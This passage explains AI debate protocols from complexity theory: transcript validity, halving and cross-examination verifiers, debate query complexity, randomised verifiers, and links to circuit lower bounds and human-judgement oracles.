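Because the transcript is valid on both inputs, the verifier must output 0 when given the transcript with w and 1 when given it with w̃. All 2k bits of the transcript are the same in both cases and the inputs differ in only one bit, so the verifier has to read that bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one such pair of inputs for each bit position to prove a lower bound on how much any verifier must read.

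The steps work for any two inputs with different correct answers, not just ones as similar as w and w̃. In the tree picture, they trace the single path that the two honest strategies share. So any input with the answer no and any input with the answer yes have exactly one valid transcript in common. This doesn't hold for inputs with the same answer. In the original two-bit game, 00 and 01 have the same valid transcripts, while 01 and 10 have none in common. The similarity of w and w̃ matters only for the conclusion about reading, because if they differed in fifty places, the verifier could tell them apart by reading any one of those places.

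### Removing a round that nobody reads

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when a verifier reads only a few bits of a long transcript, one can shorten the debate by deleting the unread parts. The proof takes some care because deleting a round can make a transcript invalid.

The verifier always reads the same bit first. Its second bit is one of at most two, depending on the value of the first, its third is one of at most four, and so on up to its limit of ℓ bits. Across all possible debates, it therefore reads fewer than 2^ℓ different bits of the input and transcript. If a debate has more than 2^ℓ rounds, there is at least one round that the verifier never reads, whatever the input and the provers. The verifier's output can't depend on that round, so the round can be removed without changing the verifier.

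The provers are harder to deal with because they see the unread round, and their later moves may depend on it. Suppose the two-bit game begins with an extra round that the verifier never reads. Suppose also that on input 00, Prover 0's strategy is to name x₁ if Prover 1's opening bit was 0 and x₂ if it was 1. This strategy always wins. But if the opening round is deleted, the strategy no longer determines a move, because it depends on a bit that nobody wrote. A transcript that names x₂ was valid after an opening bit of 1, but without that bit the strategy gives no basis for calling it valid.

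The honest prover solves this by simulating the missing round. When Prover 0 is the honest prover, it works out which bit it would have written, assumes that its opponent replied with 0, and moves on to the next round. In the example, it names x₁. When Prover 1 is the honest prover, it assumes that Prover 0 wrote 0 in the missing round, works out its reply without sending it, and then responds to whatever Prover 0 writes next.

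The assumed bit is arbitrary but safe, because the original strategy wins against every opponent, including one that would have written 0 in that round. The verifier can't distinguish the shortened debate from one with such an opponent, because it would not have read the missing bits. The two provers may imagine the round differently, with Prover 0 working out that it would have written 1 while Prover 1 assumes that it wrote 0. This causes no conflict, since on any input only one of them needs a winning strategy.

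The designer can repeat this until every remaining round contains a bit that the verifier might read. Any (k, ℓ)-debate for f can therefore be turned into one with at most 2^ℓ rounds in which the verifier reads no more bits than before (Lemma 3 of the 2026 paper). For the AND of 1,024 bits, where the verifier reads eleven bits, the lemma gives a limit of 2,048 rounds, although ten are enough. The shortened debate has new strategies, so it has its own set of valid transcripts. In the two-bit example, the record that names x₂ on 00 is not valid in the shortened debate, even though the verifier would still judge it correctly.

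### False computations in valid debates

The literature also uses "transcript" for the step-by-step record of a computation. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as the sequence of bits a program writes, one for each step, ending with its output. For a language model carrying out instructions, they define it as the text the model produces. A prover can send such a record as its message in a debate, and the record may be false. Whether this computation transcript is correct is separate from whether the debate transcript is valid.

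A small example of cross-examination, in which one prover writes out a computation and the other points to an alleged error, shows the difference between validity for an input and validity for a function. Let f be the AND of three bits, computed in two steps: g₁ = x₁ AND x₂, then g₂ = g₁ AND x₃. Alice, as Prover 0, argues that the answer is 0 and writes down a value for each step. Bob, as Prover 1, either accepts her values or points to one of them. The verifier outputs 1 if the value Bob points to does not follow from the values used in that step, or if Bob points to the final value and it is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

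On the input 110 the correct answer is 0, so Alice has the honest role. She writes the true values g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, and she wins no matter what Bob does. The computation transcript is correct and the debate transcript is valid.

On input 111 the correct answer is 1, and Bob has the honest role. Suppose Alice writes g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 0, both false. Bob's strategy is to point to g₁, where the error enters. The verifier sees that x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so g₁ should be 1, and it correctly outputs 1. This debate transcript is valid even though Alice's computation is wrong.

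Suppose that on 111 Alice writes the true values, g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 1. She has in effect conceded, and Bob's strategy is to point to the final 1. If he points to g₁ instead, the verifier finds no error in that step and outputs 0. Every step of the computation is correct, but the debate transcript is not valid and the verdict is wrong. Someone who audits a debate between two language models therefore has to check both the first model's reasoning and whether the second model responded to it as its strategy requires.

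## How the verifier reaches the answer by checking one step

If a computation starts correctly and ends with a wrong answer, at least one step in between must be wrong. A verifier that knows which step is wrong can settle the dispute by checking only that step, however long the computation is. In debate protocols, the provers search for that step so that the verifier doesn't have to.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two such protocols in their 2023 paper. Both assume that the human-judgement oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. In both, Alice argues that a program M outputs yes on input x, and Bob argues that it outputs no. M takes T steps, uses S bits of memory, and may ask the oracle a question at some steps.

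### Halving the computation

A configuration of M is a complete snapshot of the program at one moment. It records the contents of the memory, the place in memory where M is working and M's internal state. The first protocol, which proves Theorem 5.1, works with these snapshots:

1. Alice claims that M gets from its starting configuration to one that outputs yes in T steps. She writes down the configuration that M supposedly reaches halfway.
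2. Bob names the half of the computation that he says is false.
3. They repeat this with the half Bob named. After log₂ T rounds, a single step is left.
4. The verifier checks that everything Alice wrote is a possible configuration of M, and then carries out the last step itself.

For example, suppose M starts with the number 1, doubles it eight times and outputs yes if the result is above 300. The result is 256, so the correct answer is no. Alice claims that the result is 512.

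| Steps in dispute | Alice's claim about them | Alice's middle value | True middle value | Half Bob names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 8 | 1 becomes 512 | 16 | 16 | Second |
| 5 to 8 | 16 becomes 512 | 128 | 64 | First |
| 5 and 6 | 16 becomes 128 | 32 | 32 | Second |

Only step 6 is left, in which 32 supposedly becomes 128. The verifier doubles 32, gets 64 and rejects Alice's claim.

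For completeness, suppose M outputs yes. Alice can then run M once and write the true middle configuration in every round. Both halves are therefore always true, so the last step passes the check whichever halves Bob names.

For soundness, suppose M outputs no, so Alice's opening claim about all T steps is false. As in the prime-counting debate, a false claim has at least one false half, whatever middle configuration Alice writes. Bob names a false half in every round, so the verifier ends up with a single false step.

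Bob finds the false half by running M himself. If he names the first half whenever it is false, the disputed part always starts from a true configuration, so he only needs to run M once and compare Alice's snapshots with his own.

The 2023 paper and the 2024 conference version both contain a mistake at this step. The printed protocol continues with the half that Bob did not accuse, which would let Alice win by confining her lie to the accused half. The proof requires the protocol to continue with the half Bob accused.

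The honest prover runs in O(T log T) time, which means at most a constant times T log T. The provers run M for O(T) steps, and each step takes up to O(log T) time to simulate because the prover must track a position in memory. The verifier runs in O(S log T) time because it reads about log T snapshots of S bits each. It queries the oracle at most once, in the last step. A computation of a million steps takes 20 rounds, and a trillion steps takes 40.

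In the best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, the verifier's running time grows with S² rather than S. The protocol is also much more complicated and, like Shamir's theorem, fails if M consults an oracle.

### The same search in outsourced computing

Snapshots are large when a program uses a lot of memory. The state of a neural network during training can take up many gigabytes, so a verifier that has to read even one snapshot may save little work. In refereed delegation, the servers avoid this problem by sending the client only a hash of each state, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to forge.

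*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machine learning. Suppose two companies train the same network for a client and report different results. The client compares their hashes at a series of checkpoints and finds the first one where they differ. The companies rerun the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, hashing more of the states, and repeat this until the client has narrowed the dispute to one training step. The client then finds the first operation in that step where the companies disagree and performs it itself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints in each round, the companies rerun less than 6% of the training.

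Verde sends up to a hundred hashes at once instead of repeatedly splitting the computation in half, because this is quicker than many rounds of messages. Both companies also state their own results, whereas in the debate protocol only Alice writes configurations and Bob only chooses between halves.

The search works only if two honest companies get exactly the same result. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library that fixes the order, which increased running time by about 60% for a Llama model with one billion parameters. The halving protocol also needs every step to have a single correct result, which is the reason for assuming that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query.

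### Cross-examination

In the second protocol, used to prove Theorem 5.3, Alice first writes the entire computation transcript. Bob names one step he says is wrong and lists the earlier bits it depends on. The verifier reads only those bits and the disputed one. It outputs yes if the step is correct and no if it isn't.

In the doubling example, Alice might write the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 128, 256, 512. Bob names step 6, and the verifier reads 32 and 128 and rejects. Bob has to name the step where the error enters. If he had named step 7 or 8, the verifier would have accepted, because 256 and 512 are wrong but each is twice the number before it.

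If the correct answer is yes, Alice writes the true transcript and every step passes. If the correct answer is no, the true transcript ends in no but Alice's ends in yes, so the two differ somewhere. Everything before the first difference is true, so Alice's bit there does not follow from the earlier ones. Bob finds the first difference by running M and comparing the result with Alice's transcript.

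The protocol as printed leaves two requirements implicit. First, Alice's transcript must end in yes. Otherwise she could write the true transcript on an input where the answer is no, and Bob would have no wrong step to name. The verifier therefore also has to read the last bit and reject if it is no. Second, Bob must list the right earlier bits. If he listed the wrong ones, he could make a correct step look false.

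The honest provers again need O(T log T) time, but the verifier no longer reads any snapshots:

| | Halving | Cross-examination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Alice writes | About log T configurations | The whole computation transcript |
| Honest prover's time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Verifier's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Oracle queries | O(1), at most one | O(1), at most one |

Here l is the length of a question to the oracle. In the contract example, l could be the length of the passage a person has to read to judge one clause. The time the verifier needs depends on the length of that passage and hardly at all on the length of the contract.

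Canetti and colleagues use a similar check to compare two machine-learning models, such as models that predict how proteins interact. Finding the true answer for even one protein may require an expensive experiment. The learner, acting as the verifier, asks both provers to report the true answers for a sample of proteins. If the two lists differ, the learner picks one protein they disagree on and runs the experiment for that protein alone. The learner then accepts the whole list from the prover whose answer was correct. This is safe because one of the provers is honest, and the experiment has ruled out the other.

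### Why the protocol allows independent copies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination more broadly than this protocol requires. Their definition allows either prover or the verifier to question separate copies of Alice and Bob that cannot communicate. The verifier may also skip parts of the debate.

The copies stop a prover from changing its answers to suit the question. Suppose Alice has not written a transcript, and the verifier asks her for values only after Bob has named a step. She can say that 32 becomes 64 if Bob challenges step 6, or that 128 becomes 256 if he challenges step 7. Both are correct doublings, but the number after step 6 cannot be both 64 and 128. Alice could pass any single check this way even though no correct computation supports her claim.

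Suppose the verifier asks one copy of Alice for the number after step 6 and another for the number after step 7, and neither copy knows which step Bob challenged. To be safe, the copies need a fixed answer for every step. Together, these answers form a transcript that Alice has committed to without writing it down, and Bob can look for the error in it as before.

A developer can run several instances of a language model or, with less computation, question the same model after removing the earlier messages from its context. In the protocol for Theorem 5.3, Alice writes her transcript before Bob replies, so she is already committed to it and only the permission to skip matters. Separate instances are more important when the transcript is too long to write. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, earlier work showed that cross-examination extends debate between unlimited provers from PSPACE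 to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

### Cross-examining a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply cross-examination to circuits (Theorem 6). A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits by a simple rule such as AND or OR. These bits may be input bits or the values of other gates. The value of the last gate is f(x). Everyone knows the wiring, so once Bob names a gate, the verifier knows which two bits to look up and Bob cannot misdirect it.

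The rules are the same as in the earlier example with the AND of three bits. Alice, as Prover 0, writes a value for every gate, and Bob either accepts her values or names a gate. The verifier reads the gate's number, the value Alice gave it and its two inputs. It outputs 1 only if that value is wrong for those inputs or the gate is the final one and its value is 1.

When f(x) = 0, Alice writes the true value of every gate. Each value follows from the gate's inputs and the last value is 0, so the verifier outputs 0 whichever gate Bob names.

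When f(x) = 1, Bob can always make the verifier output 1. If Alice gave the last gate the value 1, he names that gate. If she gave it 0, at least one of her values is wrong. Bob goes through the gates in order, starting from the inputs, and names the first gate with a wrong value. Alice's values for both inputs to that gate are correct, so her value for the gate cannot follow from them.

Consider f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), a circuit with three gates:

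- g₁ = x₁ AND x₂
- g₂ = x₃ AND x₄
- g₃ = g₁ OR g₂

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1) the true values are g₁ = 1, g₂ = 0 and g₃ = 1, so the correct answer is 1. Alice falsely claims that it is 0. She can put the error in the first gate or in the last:

| Alice's g₁, g₂, g₃ | Gate Bob names | Values the verifier reads | Correct value of that gate | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | g₁ | g₁ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1, correct |
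| 1, 0, 0 | g₃ | g₃ = 0, g₁ = 1, g₂ = 0 | 1 | 1, correct |

In the first row, Bob would lose if he named g₃. Alice's value for g₃ is wrong, but it follows from the zeros she wrote for g₁ and g₂. In the second row, he would lose if he named g₁, because Alice's value for it is correct.

Alice has six other ways to fill in the gates, and none helps her. In four she sets g₃ to 1, and Bob wins by naming g₃. In the other two she sets g₂ to 1 and g₃ to 0, and Bob wins by naming either gate.

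The verifier reads two bits to learn which of the three gates Bob named, and three more for the gate's value and its inputs. That is five bits, but the whole input has only four, so the verifier could read less by reading the input and computing f directly. The protocol saves reading only for larger problems. In general, the verifier reads log₂ of the number of gates, rounded up, plus three bits. For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, this comes to 23 bits.

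### Cross-examining the verifier

A verifier's own work is also a computation, so the provers can do that for it as well. The cross-examination lemma (Lemma 8 of the 2026 paper) uses this idea. Suppose a debate for f has a verifier that must read and process a long transcript. If a circuit with m gates computes that verifier's verdict, the lemma turns the debate into one in which a new verifier reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits.

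The provers first hold the original debate. Alice, still defending 0, then writes the value of every gate in the old verifier's circuit, and Bob names a gate. The new verifier checks this gate as before. If one of the gate's inputs is a bit of x or of the original debate, the new verifier reads that bit directly.

The honest prover has to play well in both stages. If f(x) = 0, Alice uses her winning strategy in the original debate, so the old verifier would output 0. She can then write the true gate values, and Bob has no error to name. If f(x) = 1, Bob uses his winning strategy, so the old verifier would output 1. Alice must then either write a 1 for the last gate, which lets Bob win, or make an error that Bob can name.

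For computations without an oracle, this removes the main drawback of halving, which is that the verifier has to read whole configurations. If the halving verifier's checks take a circuit of 2³⁰ gates (about a billion), the new verifier reads only 33 bits.

Applying the lemma again, to the new verifier, does not reduce the reading further. Bob can name any of the m gates, so the new verifier's verdict can depend on any of the m values that Alice wrote, even though it reads at most three of them in a particular debate. A circuit of two-input gates whose output depends on m values needs at least m − 1 gates, so the second application would start from a circuit about as large as the first.

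The second round can slightly increase the number of bits the verifier reads. A verifier that reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, since its verdict can depend on almost 2^ℓ different bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the lemma then gives ℓ + 3 bits, three more than before. The verifier that went from a million gates to 23 bits could end up reading 26.

### What the provers have to do in return

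Cross-examination saves the verifier's time by having Alice write down everything the verifier might want to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls this "a significant sacrifice". In its example, an AI system that proposes a change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a debate that narrows step by step, the system would have to explain only the parts its opponent questions. Halving spares Alice most of the writing, but she still has to run the whole computation to know the middle configurations.

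The argument must also be one that people could have checked in full, given enough time, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as a key limitation of their results. Powerful AI systems may reach conclusions by computations that have no reasonably short record a person could follow, in which case Alice has no suitable argument to write.

Sometimes Alice has to find a solution, such as a plan, before she can argue that it works. She then writes it down, and the provers debate the program that checks it. The time limits in the theorems do not include the time she needs to find the solution.

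Bob has to find and name the error, since the circuit verifier decides for Alice if he accepts her values. He can do this here because he knows the program and can run it himself. With a looser argument, he might know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake.

Even when the program is fully specified, some steps may depend on human judgement, and Bob has to predict what a person would say. Suppose the only error in a contract review is at clause 70, but Bob wrongly expects people to reject clause 40 and challenges that instead. The person who reads clause 40 approves it, and Alice wins. The theorems exclude this case by assuming the provers have perfect access to the oracle, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede "may attribute too much power" to real AI systems.

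## How much of the transcript the verifier must read

With cross-examination, a verifier can decide a function with a million-gate circuit by reading 23 bits, but another protocol might need fewer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest ℓ for which a (k, ℓ)-debate for f exists. This is the number of bits, from the input and transcript combined, that the best possible verifier reads in its worst case.

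DQC puts no limit on k, so the provers can write as much as they like and take as long as they like. It also does not count what the verifier knows beforehand. When Bob names gate 700,000, the verifier has to know which two wires lead into that gate, and DQC does not count the work of looking this up in a diagram of a million gates.

DQC(f) is at most n, the length of the input x, because a verifier can always ignore the provers, read all of x and compute f.

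### At least log n bits

To prove the lower bound, suppose f depends on every input bit, meaning that for each position there is some input where flipping that bit changes the answer. The verifier must then consult each of the n input bits in at least one debate. As in the argument for deleting unread rounds, a verifier that reads ℓ bits consults at most 2^ℓ − 1 different bits over all possible debates. So 2^ℓ − 1 is at least n, and ℓ is greater than log n (all logarithms here are to base 2).

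For the AND of 1,024 bits, this means the verifier must read more than ten bits, since 2^10 − 1 is only 1,023. In the protocol where Prover 0 names a position, the verifier reads eleven, so that protocol is optimal.

This proof does not depend on how hard f is to compute, and hard functions can require the verifier to read many more bits. A counting argument shows this. Each verifier decides only one function, so there are at least as many verifiers that read ℓ bits as there are functions with DQC(f) ≤ ℓ. Specifying such a verifier means choosing a bit to read at each of fewer than 2^ℓ points and an output at each of at most 2^ℓ endings. After deleting rounds the verifier never reads, there are at most n + 2·2^ℓ bits to choose from. For inputs of a million bits, these choices cover only a minute fraction of the 2^(2^n) possible functions unless ℓ is above 999,900. For nearly all functions,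 therefore, debate barely reduces how much the verifier must read. But most of these functions have no description much shorter than a complete table of their values, so nobody is likely to need one decided.

### Walking down a circuit

For functions with shallow circuits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a protocol in which the verifier reads at most d + 1 bits of the transcript (Theorem 5). Here d is the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit consists of AND and OR gates, and it may negate input bits.

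The provers start at the final gate and move towards the inputs. At an AND gate, Prover 0 chooses which of the gate's two inputs to follow, and at an OR gate, Prover 1 chooses. When they reach an input bit, the verifier outputs its value, flipped if the circuit negates it. The verifier reads one bit per level to learn the path, and then the input bit.

Suppose f(x) = 0, so the final gate has the value 0. An AND gate with the value 0 has at least one input equal to 0, and the honest Prover 0 chooses it. An OR gate with the value 0 has both inputs equal to 0, so Prover 1 must choose an input that is 0. Every gate on the path therefore has the value 0, and so does the bit at the end. If f(x) = 1, the same argument works for Prover 1 with AND and OR exchanged.

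The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) has depth 2. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), Prover 1 chooses the branch x₁ AND x₂. Prover 0 must then pick x₁ or x₂, both of which are 1, so the verifier correctly outputs 1 after reading three bits. Cross-examination requires reading five bits on this circuit, and reading the whole input takes four. Three bits is also the lower bound for a function that depends on four bits.

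The walk adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson invented to study circuits. One player holds an input whose answer is 0 and the other an input whose answer is 1, and they exchange bits until they find a position where their inputs differ. The number of bits they need equals the depth of the shallowest circuit for f.

If a circuit is small but deep, with n² gates and depth n, the verifier may read n + 1 bits in the walk, which is more than the input contains, but only 2 log n + 3 in cross-examination. The type of gate also matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state Theorem 5 for circuits "over any basis", which would allow any kind of gate, but their proof only covers AND and OR. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so flipping either input changes the output, and no prover can establish the output by pointing to only one input.

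This affects parity, the function that equals 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd. A tree of XOR gates computes the parity of 2^20 bits in 20 levels. The designer has to replace each XOR gate with two levels of AND and OR gates before the provers can walk down the tree, and the verifier then reads 41 bits. Cross-examination handles XOR gates directly, so the verifier reads 23 bits.

### The functions that need O(log n) bits

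The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that a verifier can decide f by reading O(log n) bits exactly when f is in the class PSPACE/poly. Here f is a family of functions, one for each input length n, and O(log n) means at most some constant times log n.

A problem is in PSPACE if a single program solves it for inputs of every length using polynomial memory. The suffix "/poly" means that the program also receives an extra string, called advice, for each input length n. The advice can depend on n but not on the particular input, and its length grows at most polynomially with n. It does not have to be computable.

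An example shows why the theorem needs advice. For inputs of length n, let fₙ be the constant function 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts, and the constant function 0 if it runs forever. No program can compute fₙ for every n, but one bit of advice per length is enough. The debate query complexity is zero, because for each n some verifier reads nothing and outputs the right constant. The definition considers each length separately, so the verifiers for different lengths can be unrelated.

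One direction of the proof shows that every problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate whose verifier reads few bits. Such a problem has a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time verifier. That verifier, with the advice wired in, can be built as a circuit of at most n^c gates for some constant c. The cross-examination lemma then gives a new verifier that reads at most c log n + 3 bits.

For the other direction, suppose a verifier reads at most a log n bits, where a is a constant. Deleting the rounds it could never read shortens the debate to at most 2^(a log n) = n^a rounds. A table can describe the verifier's behaviour by listing, for every sequence of values it may have read so far, which bit it reads next or what it outputs. The table has polynomially many rows, so it can serve as advice. With this table, a program can search all possible debates one branch at a time, in polynomial memory,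 to find which prover can force a win.

The theorem assumes provers of unlimited power, and the honest prover would need close to that for the hardest problems in PSPACE. It would have to play perfectly in a game with an exponentially large tree of moves, and nobody knows how to do that in polynomial time. Functions with polynomial-size circuits require less computation from the provers, because an honest prover can evaluate the circuit and then either follow a path down through it or use cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the verifier can still read so little on harder problems when the provers have limited time.

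### Twenty bits for a million

In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that for a million-bit input "verification requires only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity". Twenty is the lower bound, and most of the protocols in the paper read more:

| Function of a million bits | Bits the verifier reads |
| --- | --- |
| Any function that depends on every input bit | At least 20 |
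| AND, when Prover 0 names a position | 21 |
| Parity, with XOR gates | 23 |
| Parity, with only AND, OR and NOT gates | 25 |
| A function with a circuit of n² gates | At most 43 |
| A function with a circuit of n³ gates | At most 63 |
| Nearly all functions | More than 999,900 |

Computing the parity of a million bits takes 999,999 XOR gates, and 20 bits are enough to number them. If negation is free, each XOR can be built from three AND and OR gates, which raises the length of a gate number to 22 bits. For a problem in PSPACE, a circuit that computes f directly might be enormous, so one can use the number of gates in the original debate's verifier instead.

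The amount the verifier reads therefore grows with complexity, but only logarithmically, and 63 bits is still a tiny fraction of a million. With n³ gates, 60 of the 63 bits are the address of the gate to check, and the check itself uses the other three. A person would read the address as something like a page and line number, so these totals are a poor guide to how long the judging takes.

### Verifiers that choose at random what to read

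A reader can get by with far fewer bits by choosing them at random. Suppose a string is either all zeros or half ones. To tell which, a reader who follows a fixed order may have to look at more than half of the string, while one who checks ten randomly chosen bits will miss the ones less than once in a thousand tries.

To see whether debate benefits in the same way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the verifier make random choices but keep the provers and their strategies deterministic. Their Definition 12 requires the verifier to be right with probability at least 2/3, but only on transcripts that are valid for the input. This still protects the honest prover, because a transcript stays valid whatever the opponent writes.

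Randomness helps very little, because a randomised verifier must still read at least log n − 3 bits if f depends on every input bit (Theorem 13). For each position i, the proof uses two inputs that differ only in bit i and have different correct answers, along with a transcript T(i) that is valid for both. The verifier then receives T(i) for a random i, together with one of the two inputs, chosen by a coin toss.

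A verifier that fixes its coin tosses in advance and reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can consult fewer than n/8 different bits over all possible debates. For at least 7/8 of the positions i, it never reads bit i, so it gives the same verdict on both inputs for that position and gets one of them wrong. It therefore fails the test at least 7/16 of the time. A randomised verifier is a random mixture of such fixed verifiers, so its average failure rate is also at least 7/16. A verifier that met the definition would fail at most a third of the time on every valid case, and every case in the test is valid, so no verifier that reads this few bits meets the definition. The argument needs T(i) to be valid on both inputs, because if it were valid on only one, a wrong answer on the other would not violate the definition.

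The same reasoning gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem. A verifier whose average failure rate is at most a third must be able to consult at least a third of the input positions, which takes about log n − 1.6 bits. For a million-bit input, this is 19 bits, one fewer than a deterministic verifier needs.

Theorem 14 converts a randomised verifier into a deterministic one. If the debate has k rounds and the randomised verifier reads q bits, then

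DQC(f) < q + log(2k + n) + 10.

The conversion replaces the coin tosses with a majority vote among 12(2k + n) fixed verifiers, which is enough by a theorem of Newman. A circuit with at most 66(2k + n)·2^q gates computes the vote, and the provers then apply cross-examination to that circuit. When the number of rounds is polynomial, the verifier reads only O(log n) more bits than it would with randomness. The conversion doesn't help for extremely long debates. With 2^n rounds, the logarithm alone exceeds n, so the verifier could read the whole input instead.

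### Debates in which the verifier reads a constant number of bits

Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that a verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of a debate. Theorem 13 seems to contradict this, because parity is in PSPACE and log n − 3 grows without limit.

The two results count different things. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* spells out the definition behind the earlier one. The verifier can read the whole input and work on it for polynomial time. It uses O(log n) random bits to select a constant number of bits of the debate to read, and only these bits count as queries. If the answer is yes, Prover 1 can make the verifier accept with certainty. If the answer is no, Prover 0 can make it reject with at least some fixed probability.

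Under these rules the verifier can compute parity without reading any of the debate, by counting the ones in x. It can also tell apart the pairs of inputs in the proof of Theorem 13, because it sees the bit in which they differ. A judge of this kind would read an entire contract and almost none of the argument about it. DQC is closer to the purpose of AI debate, where the contract itself may be too long to read.

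In an ordinary debate, changing a single bit can reverse the verdict, and a verifier that reads only a small random sample would probably miss that bit. Drucker therefore makes the provers write their messages in a code designed for conversation over a noisy line. If the answer is no, the honest Prover 0 can then ensure that the transcript differs in a constant fraction of its bits from every transcript that would win for Prover 1. Prover 1 adds a specially encoded proof that the transcript wins, and the verifier samples a few bits of the transcript and the proof. Condon and her co-authors had, roughly speaking, made each prover repeat all earlier moves at every turn, which squared the length of the debate. Drucker's debates are longer than the size s of the original verifier's circuit by only a factor polynomial in log s.

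Both verifiers still need a logarithmic number of bits to decide where to look. Drucker's verifier tosses about log s coins, and the cross-examining verifier reads about log m bits from Bob. Drucker explains that cutting the number of coins to a fixed fraction of log s would yield an algorithm for evaluating quantified logical formulas far faster than any now known.

### Circuit lower bounds

A function with a circuit of m gates has a debate query complexity (DQC) of at most log m + 3, so a function whose verifier must read a lot has no small circuit. If DQC(f) is at least log n + 6, then log m is at least log n + 3, so every circuit for f has at least 8n gates. This is Corollary 7 of the 2026 paper.

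It mattered because it is very hard to prove that a particular function needs a large circuit. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) calls gate elimination the most successful technique for unrestricted circuits. Gate elimination fixes inputs one at a time and counts how many gates become unnecessary. If fixing each input removes a constant number of gates, the bound is a constant times n.

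Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best proven lower bound on circuit size for problems in NP at about 5n, so a proof that one of these problems has a DQC of log n + 6 would have been a breakthrough. They took this as a warning that such proofs may be out of reach, but also thought DQC might offer a new route to circuit bounds. The 5n bound is for circuits without XOR gates. Cross-examination works with every kind of two-input gate, and the best bounds for circuits that may use all of them were lower. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) lists a bound of 3.1n by Li and Yang and one of 3.5n from a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam. The references of *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) include a bound of about 4n. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), no function in NP was known in April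 2026 to need even 10n gates.

That changed in November 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-written paper on matrix multiplication that also proves a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all entries in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that this bound implies one for ordinary circuits. The audit gives a computer-checked proof of that implication. For a list that takes up n bits, every circuit that solves the problem needs on the order of n(log n)^η gates, where η is some positive number that the proof does not determine. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits Weis with a bound that grows faster than n, and extends it to certain encodings of the satisfiability problem.

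Element distinctness is in P, and for long enough lists, n(log n)^η is more than 8n. A proof that some function in P has a DQC of log n + 6 would therefore no longer set a record for circuits. A new record would require proving that DQC exceeds log n by more than about η log log n, which keeps growing with n, though extremely slowly.

*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) proves that some problem in NE needs more than 2^n/(2n) gates at infinitely many input lengths. NE is the much larger class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in time exponential in n. Corollary 7 concerns P and NP, so this result is not relevant to it.

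The new circuit bounds do not imply that a verifier has to read more, because Corollary 7 works in only one direction. For example, a verifier can decide whether 1,000 entries of 1,000 bits each are all different by reading 32 bits, although the whole list is a million bits long. Prover 0 uses 20 bits to name two different entries that it says are equal, and Prover 1 uses 10 bits to name a position where it says they differ. The verifier reads these 30 bits and the two input bits at that position, and outputs 1 if the two input bits differ. If the list has a repeated entry, the honest Prover 0 names two equal entries, and Prover 1 cannot name a position where they differ. If the list has no repeated entry, any two entries differ somewhere, and the honest Prover 1 names that position.

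For very long lists, cross-examination does even better. A circuit that first sorts the list needs on the order of n log n gates, so the verifier has to read at most log n + log log n bits plus a constant. The superlinear circuit bound does not raise the lower bound, which remains log n.

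## What counts as correct when the verifier relies on human judgement

A question about a contract or a research paper has no mathematically defined answer, unlike the parity of a million bits, so theorists define the correct answer as the output of a procedure. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the procedure is a program M that works through the question step by step and queries the human-judgement oracle whenever a step requires an opinion. The theorems guarantee that a debate reaches M's output, but not that this output is true.

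### What M would conclude

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing studies:

1. Search the literature for studies on caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks and have no clear methodological flaws.
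3. Analyse these trials with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from one trial to another.
4. Look for what explains the differences between the trials.

The plan is M, and the existing literature is the input x. Whether a study has a "clear" flaw is a matter of judgement, so M queries the oracle. The oracle also supplies outside information that doesn't come from people, such as search results. To fit the theory, the plan needs a final rule that turns the analysis into a yes or no.

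According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper, debate should create the same training incentives as unlimited human judgement would. But even unlimited human judgement could give the wrong answer about caffeine, because journals may have published only the favourable trials or readers may overlook a flaw that many trials share. If M outputs the wrong answer for such a reason, a debate that outputs the same wrong answer still satisfies the theorems.

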